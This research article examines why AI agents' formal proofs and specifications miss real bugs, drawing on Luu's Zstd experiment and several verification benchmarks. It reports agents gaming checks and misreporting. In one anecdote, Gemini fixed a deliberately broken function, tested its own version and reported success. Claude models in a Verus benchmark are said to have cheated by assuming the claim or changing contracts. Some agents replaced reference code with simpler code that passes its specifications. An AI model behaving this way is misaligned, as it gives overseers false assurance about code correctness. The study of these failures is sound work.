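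Tomb and Joshi ran their check on four collections of Dafny code, including encryption libraries from Amazon Web Services, and it gave about 700 warnings. Roughly three-quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the axioms that Dafny itself generates, which its developers have since fixed. On one project, the new check gave 78 warnings, while the older method of inserting `assert false` gave 2,897. Tomb and Joshi caution that their check can miss gaps, because the solver's list of facts it used may include some it didn't strictly need.

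### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

Even this broader check does not flag the contract for max when its third clause (the result equals one of the inputs) is missing, although a function that always returns the largest integer would satisfy that weaker contract. The contract has no precondition that could cause a contradiction, and the proof for the correct max depends on every line of its code, so the solver uses all the labels.

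*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method, `changeCase`, that switches the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a contract for the method, and a verifier accepted the contract. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter produce some uppercase letter, so a method that returns "A" for every input would satisfy it.

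The precondition of this contract is also too strong, because it excludes characters such as "+" and "~" that the method handles correctly. A narrow precondition can weaken a proof as much as a loose postcondition. If an agent required x to be 0 in `octuple`, Verus would accept the function without further proof, but the result would cover only one of 256 inputs. An agent that keeps adding preconditions until the verifier reports no errors may move towards the empty case, in which x must be both below 3 and above 5.

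The simplest check is to keep a program known to be wrong and require the verifier to reject it. For max, this could be the version that always returns the largest integer. For a fixed bug, it could be the old code. This shows whether the specification excludes that mistake, but not whether it excludes others. The verifier may also reject the wrong program for an unrelated reason, such as a loop invariant that no longer suits the code, so a reviewer should check which condition failed.

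Mutation makes many wrong programs automatically. A tool changes one small thing at a time, such as a comparison or a constant, and counts how many of the changed programs, or mutants, the verifier rejects. FormalBench, a set of Java methods for testing language models, scores specifications in this way. Misu and colleagues worked through the result for `changeCase`, which has 33 mutants:

| Specification of `changeCase` | Mutants rejected, out of 33 |
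|---|---|
| Empty (`ensures true`) | 3 |
| The model's specification | 12 |
| The same without its precondition | 13 |
| Exact postcondition for every branch | 31 |

The score ranks the specifications sensibly but gives little help to an agent trying to improve its work. Removing the bad precondition fixes one of the two faults but adds only one point, and that point is spurious because it comes from a mutant in which the verifier couldn't prove a range check. Failures of this kind also explain the three points for the empty specification. No specification can reach 33, because two of the mutants behave the same as the original method. The score also covers only specifications that verify. One older model scored 100% on FormalBench's measure although only 0.1% of its attempts verified.

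For max, mutating the code would give false reassurance. Changing `a > b` to `a < b`, or returning b in both branches, makes the function return the smaller number for some inputs, which the two-clause contract rejects. But any mutant that still returns a or b satisfies the missing third clause, so no number of these mutants can reveal that the clause is missing.

Spec-Harness tests a specification by changing the outputs instead of the code. It removes the method's body, sets an input and an output, and uses the verifier to check whether the specification accepts that pair. For max with inputs 3 and 5, the right output is 5, and the tool's usual variations for integers produce the wrong outputs 3, 4, 6, 7 and 0. The two-clause contract rejects 3, 4 and 0 but accepts 6 and 7, so it scores 60%. The full contract rejects all five.

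The tool scores preconditions separately, by testing whether they admit inputs on which the method works and exclude inputs on which it fails. A low score shows an agent which part of the contract to repair and whether to strengthen or weaken it. The tool also avoids the spurious rejections of FormalBench's method. It runs the verifier twice, once to prove that the specification accepts the pair and once to prove that it doesn't, and leaves the pair out of the score if neither proof succeeds.

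These scores are still rough. Misu and colleagues use five example runs per method, so the scores don't reflect a wrong clause about a branch that no example reaches. They asked two doctoral students to rate 100 specifications without seeing the scores. With a threshold of 75%, a combined score for the postcondition agreed with the students' overall judgment in 67 cases.

Other recent work applies the same idea to specifications written by language models, with different sources of wrong answers. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) starts with mechanical changes to a correct program, such as swapping "and" with "or". If these aren't enough, it uses a language model to introduce subtler bugs, such as an off-by-one error. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model to generate plausible wrong outputs directly, because a weak specification is more likely to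 accept an answer that is nearly right.

However, a changed answer can still be correct. A function that finds the number 7 in the list 7, 7 can correctly return either position 0 or position 1. If the recorded answer is 0, the check treats 1 as an error and penalises a correct specification for accepting it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) points out this problem for methods with several valid outputs.

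These checks also need a source of correct outputs, normally a program that people already trust. A benchmark with reference solutions provides one. Luu's agents had no trusted Zstd decoder to consult, so they would have had to work out the correct outputs from the RFC. If they had taken the outputs from their own programs, any bug in those programs would have counted as correct behavior when they checked the specification.

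### Specifications that copy the code

The following specification is as precise as a specification can be:

```
spec fn larger(a: int, b: int) -> int {
    if a < b { a } else { b }
}

fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> (result: i32)
    ensures
        result == larger(a as int, b as int),
{
    if a < b { a } else { b }
}
```

Verus accepts this max function even though max(3, 5) returns 3, because the comparison is reversed in both the code and the specification. The proof shows only that the code matches a specification with the same mistake. Mutation testing would still give the specification an excellent score, because almost any change to the code would make it violate the specification. A test of whether the specification rejects altered outputs would also score it highly if the test treated this program's outputs as correct.

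A specification that resembles code can still be useful. If `larger` were a slow but obvious way to sort a list, and the Rust function a fast and complicated one, a proof that they agree would be valuable, because a person could judge whether the fast version is correct by reading the few lines of the slow one. The proof loses its value when the same author writes the same logic twice, as an agent tends to do when it derives the specification from code it has just finished.

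One remedy is to have different models write the specification and the implementation. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), a "Specifier" writes a Dafny predicate for a set of eligibility conditions, and an "Implementer" writes a method that must satisfy it. The Implementer can satisfy the postcondition without any independent work by having its method call the Specifier's predicate. An audit searches the generated code for such calls and removes those cases from the main result. But the audit detects only direct calls, so it would not reveal that both models had misread the conditions in the same way.

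A more direct check is to test the specification on examples whose answers come from another source. The line `assert(larger(3, 5) == 5)` would fail at once. For Zstd, the examples could come from files compressed by the official program. Like any test, this check covers only the examples that somebody thought to include.

### Assumptions that nobody proved

A precise, relevant proof can still depend on a statement that somebody added without proving it. Tools can usually list these statements. In Lean, for example, `#print axioms` shows every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that stands in for missing steps. Somebody still has to judge whether each listed statement is justified.

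Sometimes the doubtful assumption is a premise of the theorem, so a list of axioms doesn't show it. Proof engineers writing on the forum LessWrong in January 2026 give the example of a translation from Python into Lean. One might prove that the translation preserves every program's meaning, but only by assuming that the program terminates. They think this assumption could make the proof almost useless.

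A second proof checker can help catch mistakes in the first. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of its proof-checking kernel, written in C++, Rust and Lean, so a user can check the same proof with more than one. All of them would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, because they check only the proof's steps.

### Proofs about a different program

Luu's Verus agents mostly proved lemmas that were separate from their decoders' code. An agent could prove, for example, that if a copy distance is no greater than the current position, then position minus distance is not negative. This lemma is true, and it isn't vacuous, because it uses a fact about subtraction. But nothing connects "distance" in the lemma to the variable of that name in the Rust code, so the lemma would still verify if the agent deleted its decoder.

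Adding a deliberate bug to the code that runs and verifying again quickly shows whether the proofs cover that code. If the verifier still accepts everything, the proofs don't cover the part with the bug. Checking a separate formal model, such as one in TLA+, always gives the same result as before, because changes to the Rust code don't affect the model, so the remaining question is whether the model matches the code.

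A proof can miss a bug when the formal model of a program leaves out the detail that causes it. The binary search in Tomb and Joshi's example computes the middle of a range as (lo + hi) / 2. This is correct in Dafny, whose integers have no upper limit. In a program with signed 32-bit integers, lo + hi overflows once it exceeds 2,147,483,647, which can happen in an array of more than about a billion elements. A proof about the Dafny version is sound but doesn't apply to the 32-bit program.

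The LessWrong post gives this gap as one of the main reasons not to equate a proof with good code. The engineers point out that after code is translated or rewritten, somebody must show that the new version behaves like the old one. They expect language models to make this problem worse, because a model may simplify code that is too complex for it and prove the simpler version correct, even though the bugs were in the parts it simplified.

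They saw something similar when they gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting function they had deliberately broken and asked for a property-based test. Gemini wrote the test, but it also rewrote the function correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported success. This is a single anecdote about an old model, and it involved a test rather than a proof, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this. Still, a verifier would have accepted a proof about the repaired function. If the agent is supposed to leave the code alone, comparing the files before and after is enough to catch the change. Misu and colleagues do this automatically, and give no credit to a specification that comes with altered code.

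When the formal version is supposed to differ from the original, comparing their text doesn't help, so the usual check is to run both on many inputs. One of the LessWrong engineers did this with colleagues for GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages through a network. They used unit tests and property-based tests to compare their formal ACL2 model with the Go implementation.

How much such a comparison proves depends on which inputs expose the difference between the model and the program. If `octuple` had a model with unbounded integers, a test could find the overflow by trying all 256 inputs. The overflow in the binary search requires an array with a billion elements, which a random test would almost never produce. The proof may cover every input to the model, but the evidence that the model matches the program covers only the inputs tested.

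A reader of the LessWrong post replied that the engineers had left out the most obvious solution, writing the software in Lean. The theorem would then be about the same program that runs, and only the Lean compiler could introduce a difference. Compilers for other languages may have bugs too, so Lean would be no worse in this respect. One of the engineers agreed that this would make things much simpler, but expected most people who build software with AI to stay with Python and TypeScript.

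The reply is right about the gap between model and code, and lean-zip is a good example. Agents wrote this version of the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved properties of it there. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack the program. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with about 105 million executions in total, and found no memory errors in the Lean code.

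It did find two faults outside the proofs. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. This code took the size of the compressed data from the file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The second fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime calculated 24 + n in 64-bit arithmetic. With n at its maximum of 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far more data than the reserved space could hold. Every version of Lean up to that date contained this bug, and no theorem about lean-zip could have excluded it, because the theorems assume that the runtime is correct.

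Memory errors and crashes are only part of correctness, and these tools didn't check for wrong output. For that, lean-zip relies on its theorems, which someone still has to read closely. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gigabyte returns the original data. Taken alone, this is a weak specification. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, and so would a pair that used a format no other program could read. Other proofs in the project cover individual parts of the compression method. Lean also reports that the program passed the test suite, and a test that uses files from another implementation of zlib would catch both of these failures.

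## Why did the proofs miss the code that was wrong?

The agents in Luu's Zstd experiment tended to get the same few parts of the format wrong. For each mistake, there is a short property that would have exposed it, but most of what the agents proved or tested was also true of the faulty programs.

### An addition written as an OR

A compressed Zstd block contains a list of copy instructions, which the format calls sequences, and a header that gives their number. The documentation kept by Google's Fuchsia project, Fuchsia's *zstd compression format*, sets out three ways to store this number. Counts up to 127 take one byte, and counts up to 32,511 take two. For anything larger, the first byte is 255 and the next two bytes determine the count:

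```
count = byte1 + 256 · byte2 + 32512
```

The constant, 32,512, makes the three-byte form start where the two-byte form ends. Many agents joined it to the rest with a bitwise OR instead of adding it. A bitwise OR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either has a 1. This gives the same result as addition if the numbers never have a 1 in the same place, so programmers often use it to assemble bytes. But the constant has 1s in seven of the eight places byte2 occupies, so here OR can give a different result from addition.

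If byte1 is 0 and byte2 is 1, addition gives 32,768. The OR gives 32,512 because the constant already has a 1 in the place worth 256, so the decoder's sequence count is 256 too low. The two versions agree when byte2 is 0 or when it is 128, whose only 1 is in the place that the constant leaves free. For the other 254 values, the OR is wrong.

A small test file never reaches this code, because it runs only for a block with at least 32,512 sequences. Each sequence copies at least three bytes, so the block must decompress to more than 97,000 bytes. Even then, a sequence count between 32,512 and 32,767 wouldn't reveal the bug, because byte2 would be 0.

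A proof doesn't need such a file, but it does need a property that separates the two versions:

| Property | With addition | With OR |
|---|---|---|
| The count is at least 32,512 | true | true |
| The count is at most 98,047 | true | true |
| The count divided by 256 leaves remainder byte1 | true | true |
| Raising byte2 by one raises the count by 256 | true | false |
| Different pairs of bytes give different counts | true | false |
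| The count equals byte1 + 256 · byte2 + 32,512 | true | false |

An agent could prove all of the first three properties and still submit the faulty OR version. The last property is the natural postcondition for the Rust function, and a verifier could not prove it for that version. Formal tools aren't necessary to find the error, since an ordinary loop could compare the function with the formula on all 65,536 pairs of bytes.

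This is the two-byte calculation that some agents in the solver condition got wrong in Rust after proving properties of it. Luu doesn't list the properties. The agents may have proved one, such as the range, that holds for both the correct and incorrect versions. Or they may have given the solver the correct formula and made the mistake only when they wrote the Rust. In either case, they didn't compare the Rust expression with the formula.

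An existing Rust decoder, *ruzstd 0.7.2* (source on docs.rs), uses addition here and checks that the input is long enough just before it reads the bytes. A proof that the function never reads past the end of its input would depend on that check and would still hold if somebody replaced the addition with an OR.

### A stream that the decoder reads backwards

The second common mistake concerned the order of the compressed data. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post about writing a Zstd decoder in Lean, explains why the order matters. In FSE, one of Zstd's two entropy-coding methods, the decoder moves through a table of numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol, and common symbols have several states. To encode C followed by D, the compressor must choose a state for C that can lead to the right state for D, so it has to choose D's state first. It therefore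 encodes from the last symbol to the first, and the decoder reads from the end of the stream to recover the original order.

The agents worked from IETF's *RFC 8878* (2021), which repeats in several places that the decoder must read some parts of the data backwards. The decoder must read other parts forwards, including the descriptions of the FSE tables. Luu found that agents often failed to reverse the order and that their tests missed the mistake because the test data were palindromes.

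Suppose a compressor writes the numbers 1, 2, 3. A correct decoder returns 3, 2, 1, and one that starts at the wrong end returns 1, 2, 3. If the compressor writes 1, 2, 1, both decoders return 1, 2, 1 and pass the test.

A check that compressed data decompresses to the original can also miss this bug, whatever the input, if the agent's compressor and decoder have the same error in direction.

Copying expected results from a specification can also produce a wrong test. The RFC contains a worked example that encodes the symbols 0145 as two bytes, but it swaps the codes that the preceding table assigns to 4 and 5. A correct decoder using that table would return 0154. Luu doesn't mention any agent using this example, and he also gave the agents the RFC's list of corrections.

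The property that would expose the mistake belongs on the function that reads n bits. If p bits remain unread, counting from the start of the stream, a correct call does two things:

```
returns the number stored in bits p − n to p − 1
leaves p − n bits unread
```

A reader that starts from the front breaks this rule on its first call. But it can still satisfy the kind of property that Luu's Verus agents preferred, such as that a valid cursor stays in bounds after the operation. The cursor stays in bounds whether it moves down from the end to zero or up from zero to the end. Luu suggests that agents might have thought about the order differently if they had needed to prove something about reversal, though he didn't test this.

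### What a bounds proof leaves open

Bounds errors rarely caused the failures in these programs. Bugs were common in the entropy coding, where code can stay within bounds and still be wrong. In an example table from ImperialViolet with 16 states, the symbol B has five states. Two of them can each lead to two next states, and the other three can each lead to four. These ranges don't overlap and together cover all 16 states, so exactly one B state leads to each next state. Each range starts at a number called the baseline. If a faulty program set all five baselines to zero, B could lead only to states 0 to 3, but every step would still land inside the table, so a bounds proof would succeed.

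ImperialViolet's author proved a theorem about the Lean function that builds these tables. It has four parts:

- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states.
- Every next state is a valid one.
- For each symbol that occurs and each next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

The third part is a bounds property, and the fourth rules out the faulty baselines. According to the post, several language models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, though they had to change the table-building code to make it easier to reason about. This was in July 2026, two months before Luu's post. The result is good evidence that language models could prove a strong property of a bug-prone part of Zstd. It is much weaker evidence about what Luu's agents could have done in Verus, because this program was in Lean and the models had a definite theorem to prove.

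Even this theorem is a weak specification in one respect, because it doesn't require the fixed pattern in which the RFC spreads each symbol's states across the table. A program that placed them side by side could satisfy all four parts of the theorem and still fail to decode real files. The author also used the RFC's three sample tables as unit tests, which would catch the mistake.

A bounds proof can find some real bugs. When Zstd splits compressed data into four streams, a six-byte table gives the sizes of the first three. The decoder calculates the size of the fourth by subtracting those three sizes and the table's own six bytes from the total. If a program forgot to subtract the six bytes, it would place the end of the fourth stream six bytes too far along, and a bounds proof would fail. But if it swapped the second and third streams, it would return the wrong data while staying in bounds,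 so a bounds proof would miss the error. Some of the agents' tests for this feature would also miss it, because they used four identical streams.

### Naming a risk and checking it

Luu writes that the Verus agents "avoided" the parts of the code where a bug was likely. In his other conditions, agents identified the risky areas well when prompted to. This complicates two possible explanations: that the Verus agents didn't know which parts were risky, or that they knew and stayed away.

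One prompt told agents to audit and fuzz risky areas. Agents mostly ignored it at medium effort, but at xhigh effort they concentrated on FSE, Huffman coding, the decoder's state and the code that reads bits, where agents often missed bugs. However, most of the random inputs they generated were invalid, and in many runs they looked only for crashes, although a decoder that returns symbols in the wrong order usually doesn't crash. Overall, agents given this prompt did no better than agents given no instruction.

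Another prompt asked agents for an audit after they had written their programs. They did one in 152 of 160 runs, and in 151 runs they claimed to have found a problem and changed the code. They generally chose reasonable areas to audit, but often made the same mistake in the audit as in the program. In 42 runs they gave the audit to a separate agent. Those runs scored worse, although Luu notes that agents may have done this when the work was already going badly.

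In the most telling case, a medium-effort run with Luu's own short skill file, the agent identified the bitstream order as risky, worked out the correct behaviour independently and audited its code, but the program it submitted still had the order backwards. It had a relevant test, but the input was a palindrome, so reversing the order made no difference. Other agents with the same skill file also named the reversal as a risk, and they did no better on the hidden tests that covered it.

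To turn a named risk into a useful check, the agent has to imagine a specific wrong program and find an input on which that program gives the wrong answer. For the bitstream, any sequence that differs from its mirror image works. For the OR, a block with 32,768 sequences works, and for the four streams, the contents must differ. The agent also has to imagine a wrong program when it writes a proof, because it must choose a property that the program violates.

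The agents that named these risks had been prompted to test or audit the code. The Verus and Lean agents were not asked to list risky areas, so nobody knows whether they had identified these areas when they chose what to prove. "Avoided" accurately describes where the proofs were, but the data can't show that an agent recognised a hard part and decided to leave it alone.

### Which explanations have evidence?

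A Hacker News reader suggested that agents prove only trivial things because their training data contains very little Verus, TLA+, Creusot or Lean compared with ordinary code. Luu's comparison of programming languages gives this some indirect support, since agents tended to do better in popular languages, and he thinks training data is a reasonable guess at the reason. Nobody has tested the idea for verification tools, though, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the palindromes and identical streams were in ordinary tests, which are plentiful in training data.

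*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence against a simple version of this explanation, in which the model isn't proficient enough in the formal language. The paper classifies the faults in Lean specifications that Claude wrote for a benchmark. Almost all were faults of meaning, mostly missing constraints. By contrast, 48 of the benchmark's 80 flawed reference specifications encoded a condition incorrectly in Lean, such as by writing "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was needed. Claude seems to have written Lean competently but left out things the task required. This resembles what Luu saw, although the model and the task were different.

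Another possible reason is that agents did most of the formal work late. They also came late to Hegel, a library for property-based testing. They usually read the RFC, wrote the decoder and ran normal tests before they opened Hegel's documentation and added between one and four simple properties. The agents clearly worked in this order, but it is less clear what effect that had. Starting late can explain why a TLA+ model didn't shape the program. It doesn't explain why a proof missed the OR, since the right postcondition would have exposed that bug at any stage. Starting early can also cause problems. Yossi Kreinin, commenting on Luu's results, says that people who write tests before the code know less about which cases will be hard. He is less sure that this applies to agents, but it would fit the poor results of test-driven development in the experiment.

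Agents may also end up with easy properties because those are the ones that verify. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier they are to verify. They had three language models write specifications for C programs from programming contests, then ran a verifier. For 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications verified in 36.6% of cases when the model saw only the code, and in 25.2% when it also saw the written requirement.

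In one of their examples, the requirement made the proof harder. The task was to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows by one layer at a time. GPT-5.5 defined the count layer by layer when it was given the requirement, and the verifier could not prove that this definition matched the program's direct formula. When the model was given only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. The complexity of the program mattered even more. Given only the code, the three models together succeeded on 61% of attempts for programs without branches or loops and on 5% for programs with nested loops.

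An agent that keeps whatever the verifier accepts and drops the rest would therefore collect easy properties, even if it had no preference for them. This may have happened with Zstd, but Luu doesn't report how often agents attempted a harder proof and gave up, so we can't tell.

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the same misunderstanding shaped both the program and the check. Luu saw this in audits that repeated the original mistake and in the differential-testing condition, where agents compared two versions of something in 135 of 160 runs. But when the comparison might have caught a bug, they wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug in both.

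Wang and colleagues found something similar in formal specifications. They gave three models 903 incorrect programs and their requirements, without saying that the programs were wrong. A verifier accepted only 33 of these programs as meeting GPT-5.5's specifications. In 27 cases the specification described what the faulty code did, and in the other six it was too weak to exclude the fault. The split was closer for the other two models, at 48 to 35 and 36 to 33. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers sorted the specifications by running tests, which agreed only moderately with people's judgment. Further rounds of verifier feedback didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after one round of repair and then fell.

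Human contestants wrote these incorrect programs, so the result shows that faulty code can bias a specification towards the code's behaviour. It doesn't directly show that a model repeats its own misreading. An agent that checks its own work faces both problems.

Agents can come up with properties that expose real bugs in other people's code. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers properties existing code should have and tests them on generated inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python packages, and developers have fixed several of them. But the agent was built for this one job, it tested the code rather than proving it correct, and people checked its reports extensively. It also examined code it hadn't written, which may have made it less likely to share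 the programmer's mistake.

A shared misunderstanding can't explain everything Luu's agents did. An agent could prove that three numbers stay in range if they are already in range, or that a valid cursor stays valid, without misreading the RFC. The scarcity of examples and the ease of proving simple properties are still plausible explanations for those proofs, but they are untested. One test would be to have Verus agents list the riskiest functions first, require an exact postcondition on each, and record which proofs they abandon.

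## How well do agents prove properties that someone else has written?

Luu's agents may have proved trivial properties because they couldn't prove hard ones. Several research groups have measured proving ability on its own by fixing the specification in advance and counting how many proofs the agent completes.

### Small programs

In 2024, the AutoVerus project assembled 150 small Rust programs with Verus specifications, averaging 32 lines including the proof. Using the project's system, GPT-4o proved 90% of them. Loop invariants made up most of these proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues in September 2025, tested whether models could write both a program and its proof from a given specification. Models succeeded on 27% of the Lean tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 82% of the Dafny tasks.

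Newer systems do much better on small programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, in which an agent running Anthropic's Fable 5 model can delegate parts of a Lean proof to other agents. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of these. EasyProver proved or disproved the statement in every task of VERINA, a benchmark of 189 small verified programs in Lean. It did the same for 597 of 600 verification conditions from existing verification projects.

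EasyProver did much worse on translated Rust. Ganguly and colleagues had one agent solve competitive programming problems in Rust, then used a tool named Aeneas to translate the solutions into Lean. Another agent wrote statements about the translations. Numbers in these translations have a fixed width, so a proof often has to show that nothing overflows, as with `octuple`. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 52.7%. The rest may not all be failures, because Ganguly and colleagues also asked for some false statements, which a prover can only refute.

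### Functions from verified Rust systems

Yang and colleagues tested whether agents could write proofs for real system software. Their 849 tasks come from eight systems that experts had verified in Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a key-value store. The researchers left out every function that Verus could verify without hints, so that easy tasks wouldn't inflate the score.

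Each task consists of one function or lemma and everything its proof depends on. With the expert's proof included, a task averages 947 lines, of which 496 are specification. Loops are rare, at 0.08 per task compared with 1.6 in the AutoVerus programs. The tasks are difficult because their definitions are long and their lemmas build on one another. AutoVerus completed only 20% of them.

The agent could see the statements of the lemmas that the experts had used, but not their proofs, so it could rely on intermediate steps the experts had chosen. This may have helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 22 of 34 tasks with the lemmas and 20 after Yang and colleagues removed them.

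They compared two ways of running each model. In the "hands-off" setting, a general coding agent got a short prompt, Verus, the source of Verus's standard library and a program that detects cheating. In the "hands-on" setting, a purpose-built system chose among specialised agents, such as one for induction and one for bit operations, and had the model work on one error at a time. These are the shares of the 849 tasks that each model completed:

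| Model | Hands-off | Hands-on |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |

The specialised system helped the two OpenAI models, which often made syntax errors without it. In the hands-off setting, 38% of o4-mini's final proofs contained a syntax error, compared with 0.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. The Claude models did worse with the system, partly because it made them work in small steps under a 20-minute limit. On one function from the memory allocator, Sonnet 4.5 took ten such steps and found the proof too late to count. Without the system, it added 53 lines in its first attempt and finished within two and a half minutes.

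The general agent still needed the program that detects cheating. Without it, Sonnet 4 cheated in 14% of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 in 7%, for example by assuming the claim or changing a contract. The program reduced the rate to below 1.5% for every model.

Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, the operating system in the benchmark. It can't simply have remembered the experts' proofs, because Atmosphere's code was not online until November 2025, after all four models came out.

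Atmosphere also contained proofs that its developers had not finished, and Sonnet 4.5 completed 33 of 35. Ten of these were lemmas in a single file, and the model finished all ten in 12 minutes. It flagged five lemmas in the file whose statements needed correcting, and the experts agreed. According to one of these lemmas, if you remove the first element of a list, that element does not occur in the rest, which is false for the list 1, 1.

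The other 25 were functions, and the agent completed 23. But this overstates what it could do alone, because for 17 of the functions a person had already written a large part of the proof, leaving one or two facts as assumptions. Sonnet 4.5 finished 16 of these 17 proofs, but only six when it started from an empty proof.

It did worst on a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers, where it proved 37% of the tasks. The expert proofs it failed to match often used an *inductive invariant*. Suppose a counter starts at 0, each step adds 2, and we want to prove it never reaches 7. Induction on this claim fails because a counter at 5 satisfies the claim and then moves to 7. The proof succeeds with the stronger claim that the counter is always even. For the controller, the prover has to find a stronger claim of this kind about the state of a whole system.

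### Concurrent code in Coq

Programs whose threads share memory are among the hardest to verify, because a proof must cover every order in which the threads can act. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested agents on Iris, a Coq library for such proofs. Iris is a *separation logic*, which lets people reason about separate regions of memory independently. An expert can take hours or days to prove a single lemma in it.

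Kan and colleagues removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas from the four core modules of Iris and had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, write new ones. After a failed attempt, the agent received the line where the proof broke, the error message and what it still had to prove, and it could retry up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt. The most retries any lemma needed was 28, and the whole run took about 380 hours of model time.

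Most of these lemmas establish the rules of the logic and don't concern a particular program. A second set, from RustBelt, is closer to running software. RustBelt uses Iris to show that parts of Rust's standard library are safe, including `Arc` and `Mutex`, which let threads share data. The agent proved all 217 RustBelt lemmas that Kan and colleagues chose. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, of which earlier language-model provers had proved about one in eight.

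Iris has been public since 2015, so the model's training data may well include its proofs. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, the agent's proofs differ from the originals. This is weak evidence, since a model can reword an argument it has learned. They also had the agent prove 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, and it again proved them all. But Coq proofs of the same material existed, so Atmosphere remains the better evidence against memorisation.

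The Lean lemmas also show how much the agent's success depends on how somebody has divided up the proof. They cover the same material as 49 Coq lemmas, but in smaller pieces. The agent proved 90% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 76% of the Coq ones. According to Kan and colleagues, the agent often looked for a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof. In a mature library like Iris, experts have already divided the theory into lemmas and put them in a sensible order.

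### Whole repositories in Lean

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could verify many connected functions at once. They translated code into Lean from 43 repositories, 13 written in Dafny, Verus or Coq and 30 in Python. The benchmark has 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, which people reviewed by hand. In the proof-only mode, the agent receives the functions and proves the specifications. In the code-and-proof mode, it also writes the functions. Each run lasts up to 90 minutes, and a repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification.

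| Agent | Repositories solved, code and proof | Repositories solved, proof only | Specifications passed, code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 27 | 25 | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47.0% |

The best agent's failures were concentrated in a few repositories. All 343 fell in 16 of the 43 repositories, with more than half in just three, so the agent solved the other 27. If each specification had instead had an independent 87.3% chance of passing, the agent would have solved a repository with n specifications with probability 0.873^n. For the average of 63 specifications, that is about 0.02%, and we would expect the agent to solve fewer than one of the 43 repositories.

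Ye and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to chains of helper lemmas. Some specifications follow directly from the definitions, but others need a lemma that the agent has to invent, and that lemma may need another. The researchers measured the length of these chains in the repositories that GPT-5.5 had solved at xhigh in the proof-only mode, then looked at how the other runs did on the same specifications. In the code-and-proof mode, agents passed 83.9% of the specifications that needed no helper lemma and 50.6% of those with a chain of four or more. In the proof-only mode, the rate fell from 80.1% to 39.1%. These figures exclude the repositories that GPT-5.5 couldn't finish, so they probably understate the difficulty.

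An example from a contract that records deposits on a blockchain shows why long chains are hard. One specification requires that processing a batch of deposits gives the same result as making them one at a time. Simple induction on the number of deposits fails because, after the first deposit, the proof also requires that the contract's state is still valid and that several of its settings haven't changed. GPT-5.5 had to state and prove five facts together before the induction worked. The specification didn't list these facts, and an error message from Lean would show only where the simpler proof got stuck. In a long chain, an agent has to find good intermediate statements repeatedly, and one bad choice can block everything that depends on it.

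Agents struggled with inductive invariants here too. A savings contract called `piggybank` has 23 specifications, and all four agents, in both modes, proved the same 17 and failed to prove the other six. The 17 each describe a single call to the contract. One, for example, is that inserting a negative amount fails. The six describe every state that the blockchain can reach, or a whole sequence of steps, so proving them requires an inductive invariant, which is a claim that stays true after each step. Agents can sometimes find one. In the deposit contract, GPT-5.5 proved that every deposit keeps the state valid, which it had failed to prove in an earlier round of the evaluation.

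When agents completed a repository, they organised the proofs much as a person would. Helper lemmas accounted for more than 70% of the lines in a typical solution, and in 80 of the 82 complete solutions at least one lemma helped prove two or more specifications. Agents can therefore divide up a proof for themselves, at least when they have a fixed theorem to prove.

### A simpler program for the same specification

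An agent that writes the functions as well as the proofs can choose code that is easy to verify. Ye and colleagues found five cases in three repositories where an agent replaced the reference algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. In these cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications about their own code, compared with 201 when they had to use the reference code.

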